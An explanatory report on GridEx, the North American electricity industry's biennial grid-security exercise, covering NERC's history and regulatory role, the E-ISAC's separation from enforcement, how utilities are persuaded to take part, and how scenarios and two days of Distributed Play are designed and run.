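# GridEx, the North American electricity industry's recurring security exercise, and whether AI developers could run one like it

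## What GridEx is and who runs it

GridEx is a security exercise for the North American electricity industry, held every second November. Utilities (the companies and public bodies that generate, carry and deliver electricity) and government agencies practise their response to a fictional cyber and physical attack on the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) organises the exercise through its threat-sharing arm, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). NERC is an industry-run body that sets and enforces reliability standards under government oversight.

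The most recent edition, GridEx VIII, ran for three days in November 2025. It began with Distributed Play, the operational part, on 18 and 19 November. Each organisation runs Distributed Play on its own premises from shared materials, and its staff respond to simulated messages and news while the real grid operates as usual. PJM, which manages the high-voltage grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, scheduled its play from nine to five. Five months earlier, *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) outlined the scenario for PJM's member companies. The scenario begins with a heatwave and wildfires. Attackers backed by a foreign state then strike large substations, where transformers and switches join power lines, and release malware. Communications fail, and PJM loses eDart, one of its software tools. Its operators also have to work with state and local emergency managers and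 with other industries that depend on electricity or supply the power stations. Elsewhere, the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* in the trade publication RTO Insider.

At the invitation-only Executive Tabletop on Thursday 20 November, industry executives and government officials discussed the strategic and policy questions that the exercise had raised. More than 370 organisations took part in the exercise as a whole, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities (APPA, 2025). Participants included the heads of Seattle City Light and the Nebraska Public Power District. A federal government shutdown had ended shortly before, but participants said that it had not affected the exercise, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII* coverage. NERC published its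 report on the lessons from the exercise on 2 March 2026.

### Why one company's failure can spread

The United States has nearly 3,500 utility organisations. They own power stations, own long-distance lines or deliver power to homes, and many do more than one of these. Almost all of them connect to one of four large grids, called interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, the Texan and the Québec. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, treats each interconnection as essentially one large machine. Customers use electricity the instant that generators produce it, and the alternating current must stay close to 60 cycles a second throughout the interconnection. If a big generator in Kentucky stops, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the Eastern interconnection raise their output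 slightly within a fraction of a second to make up the loss.

Utilities connected their systems partly to get this kind of mutual support, but the connections also allow failures to spread. When a line goes out of service, the power it was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. If that overloads them, their protective relays, which are automatic switches, disconnect them too, and the remaining lines take on still more power.

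On the hot afternoon of 14 August 2003, when demand for electricity was high, a power station near Cleveland, Ohio, shut down. A transmission line in northern Ohio, sagging in the heat, touched overgrown trees and switched off, and three more lines did the same. The control room's alarm system had failed, and for about an hour and a half the operators tried to work out what was happening while line after line overloaded. Generators then disconnected to prevent damage, and the blackout spread through eight US states and into Ontario. An estimated 50 million people lost power, most of them customers of companies that were not responsible for the trees in Ohio.

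Operators guard against cascades by running the system so that it can survive the sudden loss of any single large component. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within its limits and prepare it for another loss. Many areas keep enough margin to lose two or three components at once. The damage from a storm or a faulty relay usually stays within that margin, but attackers can choose their targets and timing to exceed it, which is a good reason to practise for a coordinated attack separately from bad weather.

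No single utility sees enough of an interconnection to manage a spreading failure, so that job belongs to the Reliability Coordinator, the organisation with the highest operating authority over a region's grid. It monitors a wide area and can direct the companies below it, including transmission operators, which run the lines, and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told a House subcommittee that the United States has twelve Reliability Coordinator areas.

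### From voluntary council to legal authority

NERC also began as a response to a blackout. On 9 November 1965, a wrongly set relay disconnected a line near the Ontario border, starting a cascade of failures that left 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power for up to 13 hours. Two years later, members of Congress proposed a law to create a council on power coordination. The bill failed, but according to NERC's chronology of the standards, it spurred the industry to set up its own council, the National Electric Reliability Council, in 1968. The council changed "National" to "North American" in 1981, after taking in the connected Canadian systems.

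For almost four decades, NERC's operating criteria and guides were voluntary, and utilities followed them out of reciprocity, peer pressure and self-interest. FERC staff describe this system as successful for many years, but they also note that many root causes of the 2003 blackout were the same as those of blackouts from the 1960s to the 1990s, which suggests that the industry had been relearning the same lessons. A joint US-Canadian task force investigated the 2003 blackout and made 46 recommendations, including that Congress make reliability standards mandatory. Draft bills to do this had existed since at least 1998, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), but Congress passed one only under the political pressure that followed the blackout.

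Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. That section allows FERC to certify one non-governmental body, the Electric Reliability Organization, to write and enforce standards for the bulk power system. This system includes the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not the local wires that serve streets and houses. To be certified, the body had to be independent of the companies it would regulate, yet give them fair representation in choosing its directors. It also needed open procedures for making standards and impartial ones for enforcing them.

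FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization*, issued on 3 February 2006, turned these criteria into regulations. NERC applied for certification in April with 107 proposed standards, which were largely its old voluntary guides in a new form. FERC certified NERC on 20 July 2006, and the council became a corporation at the start of 2007. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the standards, which became binding that June, and asked NERC for more information on the other 24.

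The certification has no expiry date, but NERC must submit an assessment of its own performance every five years. FERC has said it could withdraw the certification as a last resort.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Anyone directly and materially affected by the grid's reliability can ask NERC for a new standard. If there is enough agreement that one is needed, a NERC committee appoints a drafting team made up mostly of industry volunteers. NERC posts the draft for public comment for at least 45 days, and then a pool of registered voters from the industry's segments votes on it. Approval requires a turnout of at least 75 percent and a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted so that no one segment dominates. NERC's board of trustees may then adopt or reject the text but not change it.

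FERC makes the final decision on each standard. It can approve a standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to write one on a particular problem, but it cannot write one itself. The law also requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. The whole process usually takes a year or more.

To enforce its standards, NERC delegates most auditing and investigating to six regional bodies. A company that breaks a standard faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that rises with inflation. NERC must file each penalty with FERC, which can confirm, change or cancel it. FERC can also bring its own cases. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, Florida Power & Light settled for $25 million, of which $10 million went to NERC, $10 million to the US Treasury and $5 million to improvements to its own system.

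Seven organisations settled over a 2011 outage that cut power to more than five million people in southern California, Arizona and Mexico. They included the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, one of NERC's six regional enforcers. The council was answering for its own work as an operator, because it was also the Reliability Coordinator for the west at the time.

NERC is a regulator-adjacent body, meaning an organisation that an industry largely runs but to which a public regulator has given duties or powers. Robb calls it a "regulatory authority", while First and Faugust write of a "self-regulatory" regime, and both are partly right. Engineers from the utilities draft the standards, and the utilities vote on them. A committee elected by twelve membership sectors chooses the trustees, who must have no financial ties to the industry. But the standards bind no one in the United States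 unless FERC approves them.

### Who pays

Retail electricity customers pay for NERC through the companies that deliver their power. NERC divides its costs and those of the regional bodies among these companies in proportion to the energy their customers use. The industrial company Alcoa challenged this method in court and lost in 2009.

The budget goes through several rounds of review each year. *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026) sets out the steps for the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of the six regional bodies. MRO took public comments until 2 June 2026 and planned to submit the budget to its board on 11 June. NERC's trustees vote next, and FERC usually rules in October or November. The draft would raise the charge to companies in MRO's region from $26.2 million to $26.7 million.

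FERC accepted the 2026 budgets, RTO Insider reported. In July 2026, three associations of publicly owned and transmission-dependent utilities, whose members help pay for NERC, asked it to give more weight to affordability and to tie its spending to measurable performance (APPA, LPPC and TAPS, *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget*, 2026). The E-ISAC is part of NERC, so the request also covers its programmes, including GridEx. Utilities that take part in the exercise also pay for their own planners' and players' time.

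### Canada

The Eastern and Western interconnections extend into Canada, where FERC has no authority and the provinces regulate reliability. While it was applying to FERC in 2006, NERC therefore also sought recognition from eight provinces and the federal National Energy Board. Each government can adopt NERC's standards for its own territory. Québec's state-owned utility had followed the existing standards voluntarily, and the province passed its own reliability law, Bill 52, in 2006, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11* recounts. NERC's bylaws reserve a proportional share of board seats for Canadians. Canadian organisations have also taken part in GridEx since the first edition. A purely American exercise would leave out companies whose lines and generators are part of the same interconnected grid.

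### The E-ISAC and the chief executives' council

The E-ISAC collects reports of cyber and physical threats from utilities, analyses them and sends warnings and advice back to the industry. NERC keeps it organisationally separate from the staff who enforce standards because this affects whether utilities will talk to it.

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is a group of utility chief executives that deals with the federal government in a crisis. Unlike NERC, it does not write standards or issue fines. The Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security lead its government counterpart, the Energy Government Coordinating Council. According to Robb, the ESCC held calls ahead of a winter storm for the first time in January 2026, before Winter Storm Fern brought ice and extreme cold to the eastern two-thirds of the United States.

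A serious attack would therefore start several chains of communication at once. Operators would communicate with their Reliability Coordinator, security staff with the E-ISAC and law enforcement, and chief executives with cabinet departments through the ESCC.

### The first exercise

NERC held the first GridEx on 16 and 17 November 2011. The exercise's stated purpose was to test the industry's readiness to respond to a cyber incident and the crisis plans of the utilities and NERC. NERC borrowed the design of Cyber Storm, the Department of Homeland Security's existing series of cyber exercises, in which participants responded from their normal workplaces. NERC described GridEx as the first large exercise specific to the electricity sector. Planning took eight months and four conferences. Seventy-five organisations joined: 48 utilities, 21 government and academic bodies, and six of NERC's regional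 entities.

In the scenario described in NERC's after-action report (2012), intruders break into substations and backup control centres and fit small devices between keyboards and workstations to capture operators' passwords. The break-ins look like copper thefts. The intruders use the passwords to plant malware that corrupts the readings operators rely on, spreads between companies through the protocol their control systems use to communicate, and then crosses into office networks. Operators can no longer trust their screens or the data their neighbours' systems send. The exercise simulated about three days of crisis in a day and a half. Senior executives and officials held a tabletop discussion during the operational play, whereas in 2025 the discussion took place on a separate day afterwards.

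Utilities sensibly cut the infected connections, switched to manual operation and isolated their office networks, although several had not realised how many people manual operation needs. At several companies, grid operations and IT staff worked together on a security incident for the first time. Some companies used their storm plans, which do not suit an attack in which the adversary is still inside the system. Utilities shared information freely with one another but much less with NERC and the government.

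The exercise exposed problems in NERC's procedures. Its rules allowed FERC up to five days to review an alert before NERC could send it to the industry, which was far too long when malware was already spreading. NERC also tried out its process for writing an emergency standard during the simulated crisis, and players objected that this would pull people away from restoring the system.

NERC concluded that the exercise had met all its objectives, based on participants' questionnaires and interviews and the exercise controllers' observations. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton prepared the report for NERC, and nobody outside the exercise measured how well participants performed. Some important Reliability Coordinators and regional grid operators did not take part, so utilities had to simulate conversations with organisations that would direct them in a real emergency. The specific faults NERC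 reported are better evidence than its overall verdict, because it had no obvious motive to invent them.

### The editions so far

The exercise has taken place every two years since, as SANS notes in its *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. NERC has numbered each exercise from the second onward with Roman numerals.

| Edition | Date |
|---|---|
| GridEx 2011 | 16–17 November 2011 |
| GridEx II | November 2013 |
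| GridEx III | November 2015 |
| GridEx IV | November 2017 |
| GridEx V | November 2019 |
| GridEx VI | November 2021 |
| GridEx VII | November 2023 |
| GridEx VIII | 18–20 November 2025 |

NERC plans GridEx IX for 2027, and its report on the 2025 exercise already lists improvements for it, according to APPA.

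## Persuading utilities to take part without a legal duty

No law or reliability standard requires a utility to join GridEx. NERC, which can fine utilities for breaking its standards, asks them to take part and then tell its threat-sharing arm what went wrong. A utility that plays honestly may find problems that an enforcer would normally want to know about, such as an outdated incident plan or staff who cannot run the backup control centre. NERC has therefore had to convince utilities that taking part carries no penalty and is worth their staff's time.

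### The terms of GridEx IV

NERC's *GridEx IV Fact Sheet* describes the terms for the November 2017 exercise. Participation was voluntary, and each utility decided how much to do based on its resources and objectives. NERC answered the question of whether it would review compliance during the exercise with "Compliance is not a part of the exercise", and called GridEx a "learning environment". This in effect assured utilities in advance that NERC would not use the exercise to monitor them or enforce its standards against them. NERC did not cite a rule behind the assurance or explain what would happen if a utility discovered a real violation while taking part.

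NERC also kept out the media and the public. Only registered utilities and people they invited, such as suppliers and local police, could take part. NERC did not disclose the scenario or the names of participants. Each organisation could tell journalists that it was taking part, but it was not to reveal details of the exercise and had to refer questions about them to NERC's press staff. NERC would speak publicly only about the grid as a whole, never about one company. Under these rules, a utility that did badly could learn from the exercise without its customers or its state regulator reading about it.

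Reporting back was voluntary too. NERC asked organisations to complete a survey after the exercise and encouraged them to share their lessons with the E-ISAC.

### Separating the E-ISAC from enforcement

The assurance depends on how well the E-ISAC is separated from the NERC staff who investigate violations. NERC's code of conduct bars E-ISAC staff from passing on information about possible violations and bars compliance staff from trying to get it from them. NERC described these rules to the trade publication Utility Dive in 2023 and said that the two groups have separate staff and a firewall between their computer networks. According to Tom Alrich, a security consultant, NERC also built a physical wall through its Washington office.

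E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) sets out the current terms for members. The E-ISAC conducts no compliance or regulatory reviews. It discloses confidential or attributable information only with the member's explicit consent, and removes identifying details before circulating a report more widely. Members can also post on its portal without giving their name. These terms concern real incidents and threats, and the guide does not mention GridEx. But the E-ISAC handles both these reports and the exercise, so a utility can judge whether to trust the exercise by how the E-ISAC treats its everyday reports.

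The E-ISAC also follows the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams in many industries use to mark how widely a document may be shared. Red restricts it to the individuals who received it. Amber lets them share it within their own organisation and with clients who need it, and green lets them share it with their wider professional community. Clear, which was called "white" until 2022, sets no limit. NERC marked the GridEx IV fact sheet white. The labels are not legally binding and work only as long as recipients respect them.

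Competition law is a further concern, because some of the companies that plan GridEx together sell electricity in the same wholesale markets. NERC's antitrust guidelines allow participants in its activities to discuss reliability, but not prices, internal costs, the division of customers or territories, or group refusals to deal with a supplier. Planners may therefore talk about a weakness in a manufacturer's equipment, but they may not agree to stop buying from that manufacturer.

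Despite the separation, a utility that tells the E-ISAC about a real incident must still file any report that the reliability standards or other rules require. The separation also does not extend to the writing of standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC has had to reassure FERC that the E-ISAC does not breach utilities' confidentiality when it shares information for developing standards. A weakness that many utilities reveal could therefore lead to a new rule that binds all of them, even if no utility is fined for the weakness.

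### Why utilities' lawyers remained wary

Some utilities did not find these safeguards sufficient. CSC 2.0 (2023), a group that continues the work of a cyber-security commission created by Congress, interviewed officials and people in the industry about how companies and government cooperate. It learned that in-house lawyers "on occasion" advised electricity companies not to share certain information with the E-ISAC. The lawyers feared liability because the E-ISAC belongs to NERC, which answers to FERC.

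Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems told Utility Dive that the concern was common and often hindered open sharing. Alrich thought it overblown, but he noted that the wall through the office had not reassured the lawyers. NERC replied that its safeguards had worked "effectively and without fail". All of them may be right, because NERC was saying that nothing had leaked, whereas a lawyer has to consider what could leak in future, or what a court or regulator could demand. A single company also gains little from its own disclosure, since most of the benefit goes to other utilities. CSC 2.0 relied on interviews and gave no figure for how often lawyers intervened, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but utilities' reticence towards NERC in the first GridEx is consistent with the concern.

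One remedy would be to move the E-ISAC out of NERC. Fabela suggested the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, as a natural home, though he warned that federal agencies lag behind private companies in this work. CSC 2.0 expected the E-ISAC to lose important funding and relationships if it moved, and called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution". General membership of the E-ISAC is free, while most other industries' information centres charge a fee. Being part of NERC makes lawyers nervous, but it also gives the E-ISAC the money to admit utilities that could not afford to pay.

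NERC has kept the E-ISAC in-house and tried to show utilities how it works. Its Industry Augmentation Program brings security specialists from utilities into the E-ISAC for a week at a time. According to the security news site HSToday, they share experience with its analysts and see how the staff protect the information they receive. These visits can build confidence in the analysts, but they do less to reduce the legal risk, which depends on NERC's rules and FERC's powers.

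Companies that talk to the federal government may also worry that the public could obtain the records. From 2006, agencies and companies could discuss sensitive weaknesses through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was exempt from the law that requires federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records. The Trump administration closed the council. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that the government could not rebuild companies' trust unless Congress enacted lasting legal protection for information sharing.

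The closure affects the ESCC, the council of utility chief executives, more than it affects control-room staff. Jesse Sythe, who manages GridEx at the E-ISAC, said before the 2025 exercise that the ESCC had been left in "a bit of a limbo state", and expected a new arrangement to replace the old one. Sythe was speaking on *From Simulation to Application*, a podcast by ArmorText, which sells secure communications. Executives and officials still met for the tabletop that November, though the loss of the exemption may have made them more careful about what they said.

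### Credit for required tests and training

Utilities have to test their incident response plans whether or not they join GridEx, and NERC lets them count the exercise towards that duty. Under NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, they must test their plans at least once every 15 calendar months for the computer systems that matter most to the grid (CIP-008) and every 36 months for lower-impact systems (CIP-003). Daniel Graham, chief security and compliance officer at Basin Electric Power Cooperative, set out both intervals in an article for MRO after GridEx VIII and recommended the exercise as a way to help meet them.

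GridEx takes place every 24 months, which is often enough to meet the testing deadline in CIP-003 but not the one in CIP-008. A utility that tested its plan in November 2025 has until November 2028 to test it again under CIP-003, and GridEx IX will come before then. Under CIP-008 it must test again by February 2027, well before GridEx IX, so it needs to run at least one exercise of its own. Graham points out that utilities can reuse the smaller GridEx packages for this in years without a main exercise.

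Letting utilities count GridEx as their CIP-008 test also ties the exercise slightly to the compliance system, which NERC otherwise keeps separate. CIP-008 requires a company to keep records of its test and to document any lessons within 90 days, and an auditor can ask for both. A utility that counts GridEx as its test therefore produces evidence that its enforcer can examine. But the utility chooses to do this, and the standard requires it to hold a test and follow it up without setting a level of performance that staff must reach.

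Utilities can also use the exercise to practise other required procedures. NERC listed several for GridEx IV: reporting disturbances, working without the main control centre, restoring critical computer systems and filling in the Department of Energy's incident form. Individual staff can benefit too, because grid operators need continuing education hours to keep their NERC certificates, and NERC planned to award these for active play in 2017. It hoped to arrange the same for people with certificates in information technology or physical security. Figuli (2025) told PJM's member companies in *NERC GridEx VIII* that the 2025 exercise would also carry credit.

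NERC does not recruit alone. PJM sent invitations to its members' operations and training committees in February 2025, nine months before the exercise, then held a first planning meeting for outside organisations on 29 May and asked companies to confirm by 30 June. Utilities presumably find it harder to ignore an invitation from the organisation that directs their operators every day than one from a distant exercise team. Registration for GridEx IX was open by October 2026, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026).

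### Observers, boxes and slide decks

A utility that is unsure about GridEx can begin by observing. In GridEx IV, an active organisation joined the planning meetings, adapted the scenario to its own system and communicated with other participants during play. An observing organisation received the same planning materials, including the injects (simulated news or data that prompt players to respond), but did not contact anyone outside the organisation and could talk through the events around a table. Organisations could switch between the two roles as they learned what suited them, although NERC encouraged newcomers to play actively from the start.

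Observing lets a company see what the exercise would demand of it before it reveals anything to others. Of the organisations that observed GridEx III in 2015, 30 percent took an active part in GridEx IV two years later, but the rest observed again or stayed away.

Even observing takes time that a small utility may not have. In the ArmorText interview, Sythe said that some companies can put more than 20 people on their planning teams and prepare for a year, while others can spare one person, who may have five other jobs. Sythe called these people "five-hat heroes" and said that seeing how much material there was for GridEx VII could be enough to make them decline.

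The E-ISAC therefore added two lighter options in 2025. GridEx-in-a-Box is a small live exercise with two short scenarios, a physical attack and a cyber attack. Each has an abbreviated Master Scenario Event List, a timed list of injects from which the planner picks those that fit the utility's systems. The second option is a ready-made tabletop exercise with slides and notes for the discussion leader. One employee can run it with little preparation, in a meeting room or remotely, without simulating anything in real time. APPA also made a particular effort to recruit publicly owned utilities that seldom get to practise their plans.

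Electric cooperatives are owned by their customers and are often small and rural. Seventy-seven joined GridEx VIII, up from 35 in 2023, according to *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* from NRECA, their national association. NRECA also adapted the E-ISAC's material into a five-hour live webinar in which a fictional utility, Uncanny Valley REA, worked through the attack. The webinar drew another 140 people from cooperatives, and 86 joined a discussion afterwards. Viewers could follow a whole exercise without revealing anything about their own companies.

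Michael Ball, the E-ISAC's chief executive, credits the new options for the rise. They probably helped, but the associations were recruiting at the same time, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Accounts of the wider increase also differ. Utility Dive reports Ball as saying that small and medium-sized utilities made up about 70 percent of the additional organisations, while APPA quotes him on a 70 percent increase in those utilities' participation, which is a different quantity. Either way, a utility that spends an afternoon with a slide deck tests much less than one that plays for two days.

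### Would compulsory participation work better?

Michael Mabee, who writes a blog critical of grid security, asked after GridEx IV whether a voluntary exercise was enough to protect critical infrastructure (Mabee (2017), in *GridEx*). CSC 2.0 similarly concluded that voluntary partnerships are central to protecting American infrastructure in general but are not enough by themselves. The obvious alternative is to require utilities to take part and to grade their performance.

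Compulsory participation would certainly improve coverage. Ball (2025) told a House committee that the E-ISAC serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations, about five times the number that joined GridEx VIII. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because one big utility can serve more people than a hundred small ones, but the companies that stay away may well include those with the weakest plans. Compulsion could also prevent a repeat of 2011, when some important Reliability Coordinators did not take part. Grades from independent assessors would make it possible to compare companies with one another and with their own earlier results.

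American nuclear power stations are already subject to this kind of regime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each one to hold an emergency exercise every two years, which inspectors evaluate, and it stages mock armed attacks at least every three years. The commission oversees a few dozen sites of broadly similar design and has resident inspectors at them. GridEx participants range from PJM to a rural cooperative with one part-time planner, so assessors would find it hard to hold them to a common standard.

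Grading would also change how utilities play. Each planner chooses and adapts the injects, and a good planner picks the ones most likely to cause trouble. If a poor result could lead to a fine, planners would have a strong incentive to pick events their company handles well. NERC would then have to impose one scenario on everyone, and utilities would lose the freedom to test their own weak points. Players would have reason to follow the written procedure even where it was failing, and lawyers would want to read the survey answers before anyone sent them. No one has run GridEx both with and without grading, so this loss of candour is a prediction. Evidence from CSC 2.0 supports it, since some lawyers advised silence even though NERC separates the E-ISAC from enforcement.

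A narrower duty would avoid much of this. CIP-008 already requires companies to test their plans, but it lets them choose the form of the test and does not grade the outcome. A similar standard could require Reliability Coordinators to join GridEx without penalizing them for poor performance. Other participants cannot play realistically without them. The requirement might add little in practice, since Sythe said in 2025 that the E-ISAC had brought together teams from every Reliability Coordinator in North America for the last couple of exercises.

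For the smallest utilities, time seems to be a bigger obstacle than fear of NERC. Sythe says they declined because of the workload, and the number of cooperatives taking part more than doubled once lighter options were available, even though the E-ISAC was still part of NERC. A legal duty would make more small utilities take part, but it would not provide the staff to do the planning.

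## Writing the scenario and running two days of Distributed Play

The E-ISAC writes one scenario for hundreds of organisations. Planners at each organisation adapt it and run it for the players, who respond without knowing what will happen next. A planner who has read the whole scenario can't also be a player, so a small utility may have to use its best security specialist as a planner and test its response without them.

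### The planning cycle

The E-ISAC and the planners hold initial, midterm and final planning meetings, the standard stages in the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on exercises. Under that guidance, organisers agree on the objectives and scope at the initial meeting and work through the draft scenario and staffing at the midterm meeting. By the final meeting, they should only be checking finished documents.

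For GridEx VIII, the E-ISAC scheduled the midterm meeting for 25 February 2025, almost nine months before play. Sythe (2025) described the schedule and accompanying training in *GridEx Planning*, a talk for NERC's regional body in Texas. An introductory webinar had already taken place.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Webinar on securing participation |
| 25 February | Midterm planning meeting |
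| 25 March | Webinar on the new event lists |
| April | Webinar on planners' tools |
| May | Webinar on supporting material for injects |
| June | Webinar on last steps, with questions |
| September | Webinar for players |
| 18–19 November | Distributed Play |

The training covered recruitment before the event list. A planner in the security department usually has no authority over the control room, the press office or the legal team, but the exercise needs people from all three for two working days. Sythe advised planners to win over senior management, build a planning team with assigned roles, and recruit partners inside and outside the company.

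Sythe also told planners to base their objectives on past incidents and exercises. For example, if a utility's staff could not reach the county emergency office during the last big storm, its planner can make reaching that office an objective and choose events that force players to try again.

The E-ISAC develops the scenario and its supporting tools with specialists from the industry. US national laboratories and the SANS Institute, a cyber-security training organisation, have also advised on them. This expertise is mainly useful for making the attack plausible. An engineer who can see that an attack would never work on the company's equipment will probably stop taking the exercise seriously. Players need to see the attack's effects, such as a false reading or a circuit breaker that opens without a command, but the materials don't need to explain how to cause them. Such instructions would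 be dangerous in a package that goes to hundreds of organisations.

### The event list and the simulated world

Registered planners download the materials from a restricted website. These include the scenario narrative, the Master Scenario Event List, supporting documents for the injects, evaluation forms and a directory of other planners.

The Department of Homeland Security's standard format for an event list gives each inject one row. The row lists the time, a summary of the event, the person who delivers the inject, the player who receives it, the response the planner expects and the objective that response would test. For example, if a guard's phone call should lead the control room to warn the Reliability Coordinator, the planner can check whether that warning went out. If it did not, the planner can send another inject to prompt it and record that the players needed help.

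Planners then fit the list to their own organisation. They replace a generic substation with a real one, change the times and drop events that involve equipment the company does not own. Some deletions affect later events. For example, a utility that owns no long-distance lines can drop an attack on one, but its planner still has to decide how much power the utility loses when a neighbour's line fails.

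Sythe did this job before joining the E-ISAC. According to Gate 15 (2026), from 2013 he coordinated GridEx II to VI at the Connecticut control centre of Eversource, a New England utility, where he managed the injects and event list and built scenarios for a full-fidelity simulator. Such a simulator reproduces the control room's displays and calculates how the grid would respond to an operator's actions. If an operator closes the wrong breaker, the simulated power flows change and another line may overload. Planners without a simulator have to work out these effects themselves and pass them to players by phone or on paper, which is slower and makes it easier for a bad decision to have no consequences in the exercise.

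Players also need news and social media from outside the company to respond to. For GridEx VIII, the E-ISAC replaced an earlier tool with ATSsim Media, a website that simulates both. Planners use it to create stories and posts for press officers and threat investigators. A press officer might find a rumour that the blackout will last a month, and have to decide whether to answer it before the engineers know how long repairs will take. An investigator might find a post by someone claiming responsibility for the attack.

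The E-ISAC's members' portal carries incident bulletins and security briefings. Players who use it in their daily work have access to a separate exercise version, so they can practise with a familiar tool without confusing simulated threats with real ones. Utilities that choose GridEx-in-a-Box, the smaller live version, can use both the exercise portal and the media simulation. Sythe did not list either for the tabletop version.

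### The GridEx VIII scenario

The standard version of GridEx VIII began with Move Zero, a set of events in the week before play. Cyber and physical attacks then unfolded in real time over two days, with extra attention to recovery at the end.

Communications were a major theme. One objective listed in SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025) was to review participants' primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods of communication. A control room might list its ordinary phone line, mobile phones, satellite phones and radio, in that order. The list works only if the people at the other end have the same equipment and know when to switch to it. Other objectives were to practise coordination between companies across a Reliability Coordinator's area and with the gas, telecommunications and water industries.

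NERC's March 2026 report also covers an attack by several drones on a nuclear power station's switchyard, where its generators connect to the grid, and on a transformer station. Utility Dive described this as one of the exercise's scenarios, and Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* places it in the executives' tabletop, so it was apparently not part of the two-day operational play.

### How a medium-sized utility might play

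GridEx VII, in November 2023, had a Move 0 before play and four moves over the two days. The example below uses the same structure to show how an exercise works at a medium-sized utility that owns some high-voltage lines, a gas-fired power station, and main and backup control centres. The injects are invented, and the larger events follow the outline that PJM gave its member companies for 2025.

In Move 0, a security analyst reads an exercise bulletin about hackers probing utilities' networks. The next day, the IT help desk is told that an employee who is on holiday has logged in, and a guard reports someone photographing a substation. Each event is routine alone, and each reaches a different department. The analyst has to find out about all of them, decide whether they are connected and choose whom to tell. The obvious calls are to the E-ISAC and the local police. CIP-008 also gives utilities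 until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt to compromise certain important grid systems, so someone must decide whether the login qualifies.

In Move 1, on the first morning, heat has raised demand and wildfire smoke threatens a line. The planner tells the control room that breakers have opened at a large substation. A second caller, playing a field worker, reports damage to a transformer. The shift supervisor has to bring the remaining lines back within their limits and calls the Reliability Coordinator, who may order the utility to cut power to some customers. If so, the operator repeats the order back, as NERC's standards require, and has to carry it out unless doing so would endanger people or equipment or break the law.

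Meanwhile, the security manager calls the police and learns that they will not let repair crews into the substation until officers have searched it. The control room needs to know this because it changes the estimate of when the substation will return to service. Someone also has to file the Department of Energy's incident form, which is due within an hour when a physical attack causes a major interruption.

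**Move 2.** That afternoon, the IT team finds malware on the office network, and some control-room readings no longer match what field staff see on their instruments. The head of IT wants to cut the link between the office and control-room networks. This could stop the malware, but it could also cut off data that the utility uses to dispatch crews and estimate repair times. The supervisor and the head of IT have to agree on who may give the order, preferably by following a written plan. They then warn the Reliability Coordinator and neighbouring utilities that the company's data may be wrong.

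Once the company determines that the malware has disrupted a system covered by CIP-008's reporting rule, it has one hour to notify the E-ISAC and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The planner can make the move harder by having the cyber specialists work from home, where they lose access once the office network goes down. After GridEx VII, NERC recommended that utilities refine how they communicate and respond when staff work partly from home.

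Move 3 begins on the second morning, when the planner announces that phones and internet connections have failed. The operators try a satellite phone and may find it uncharged, or find that their number for the Reliability Coordinator is out of date. Because the operators can't trust their displays, the supervisor considers moving to the backup control centre. NERC's standards allow no more than two hours for the switch, and staff must keep the grid under control throughout.

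At the same time, the county emergency manager asks which hospitals and water pumps will get power first. The gas supplier reports that an electric compressor has stopped on the pipeline that supplies the utility's power station. If the compressor is on one of the circuits the utility has been switching off, the operators have been cutting off their own fuel. They then need to restore that circuit and find another to disconnect, with the Reliability Coordinator's agreement.

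**Move 4.** The players turn to recovery in the afternoon. Operations managers ask other utilities for crews and a spare transformer, since a new one can take years to arrive. IT staff want to wipe and reload the infected computers, while an FBI agent, played by a real agent or by the planner, wants to preserve the evidence. The chief executive has to decide what to tell customers and, through the ESCC, the federal government. The hardest technical decision is when to reconnect the systems, because malware that survives on one machine could restart the attack.

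### Central control or local control

A central control team directed the early editions of GridEx. From GridEx IV in 2017, planners ran play in their own organisations, and GridEx VI in 2021 had no central control function.

Local control makes a large exercise much easier to run. If each of the 370 or so organisations in GridEx VIII received only ten injects a day, a central team would have to deliver about 7,400 over two days and follow the responses. It would also need to know which substations matter most to each company, who is on duty and what equipment they use. Local planners already know most of this. They can also slow the exercise down when players are having a useful argument, or add another failure when players are coping too easily.

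The drawback is that players in different companies may not experience the same emergency. Sythe describes GridEx as a set of overlapping exercises, in which organisations use different versions of the scenario and coordinate with others in their region. Suppose one utility's planner writes in the destruction of a transformer near the border with a neighbouring utility, but the neighbour's planner leaves that event out. When the first utility's control room calls for help, the neighbour's operators will be working from a scenario in which the transformer is intact.

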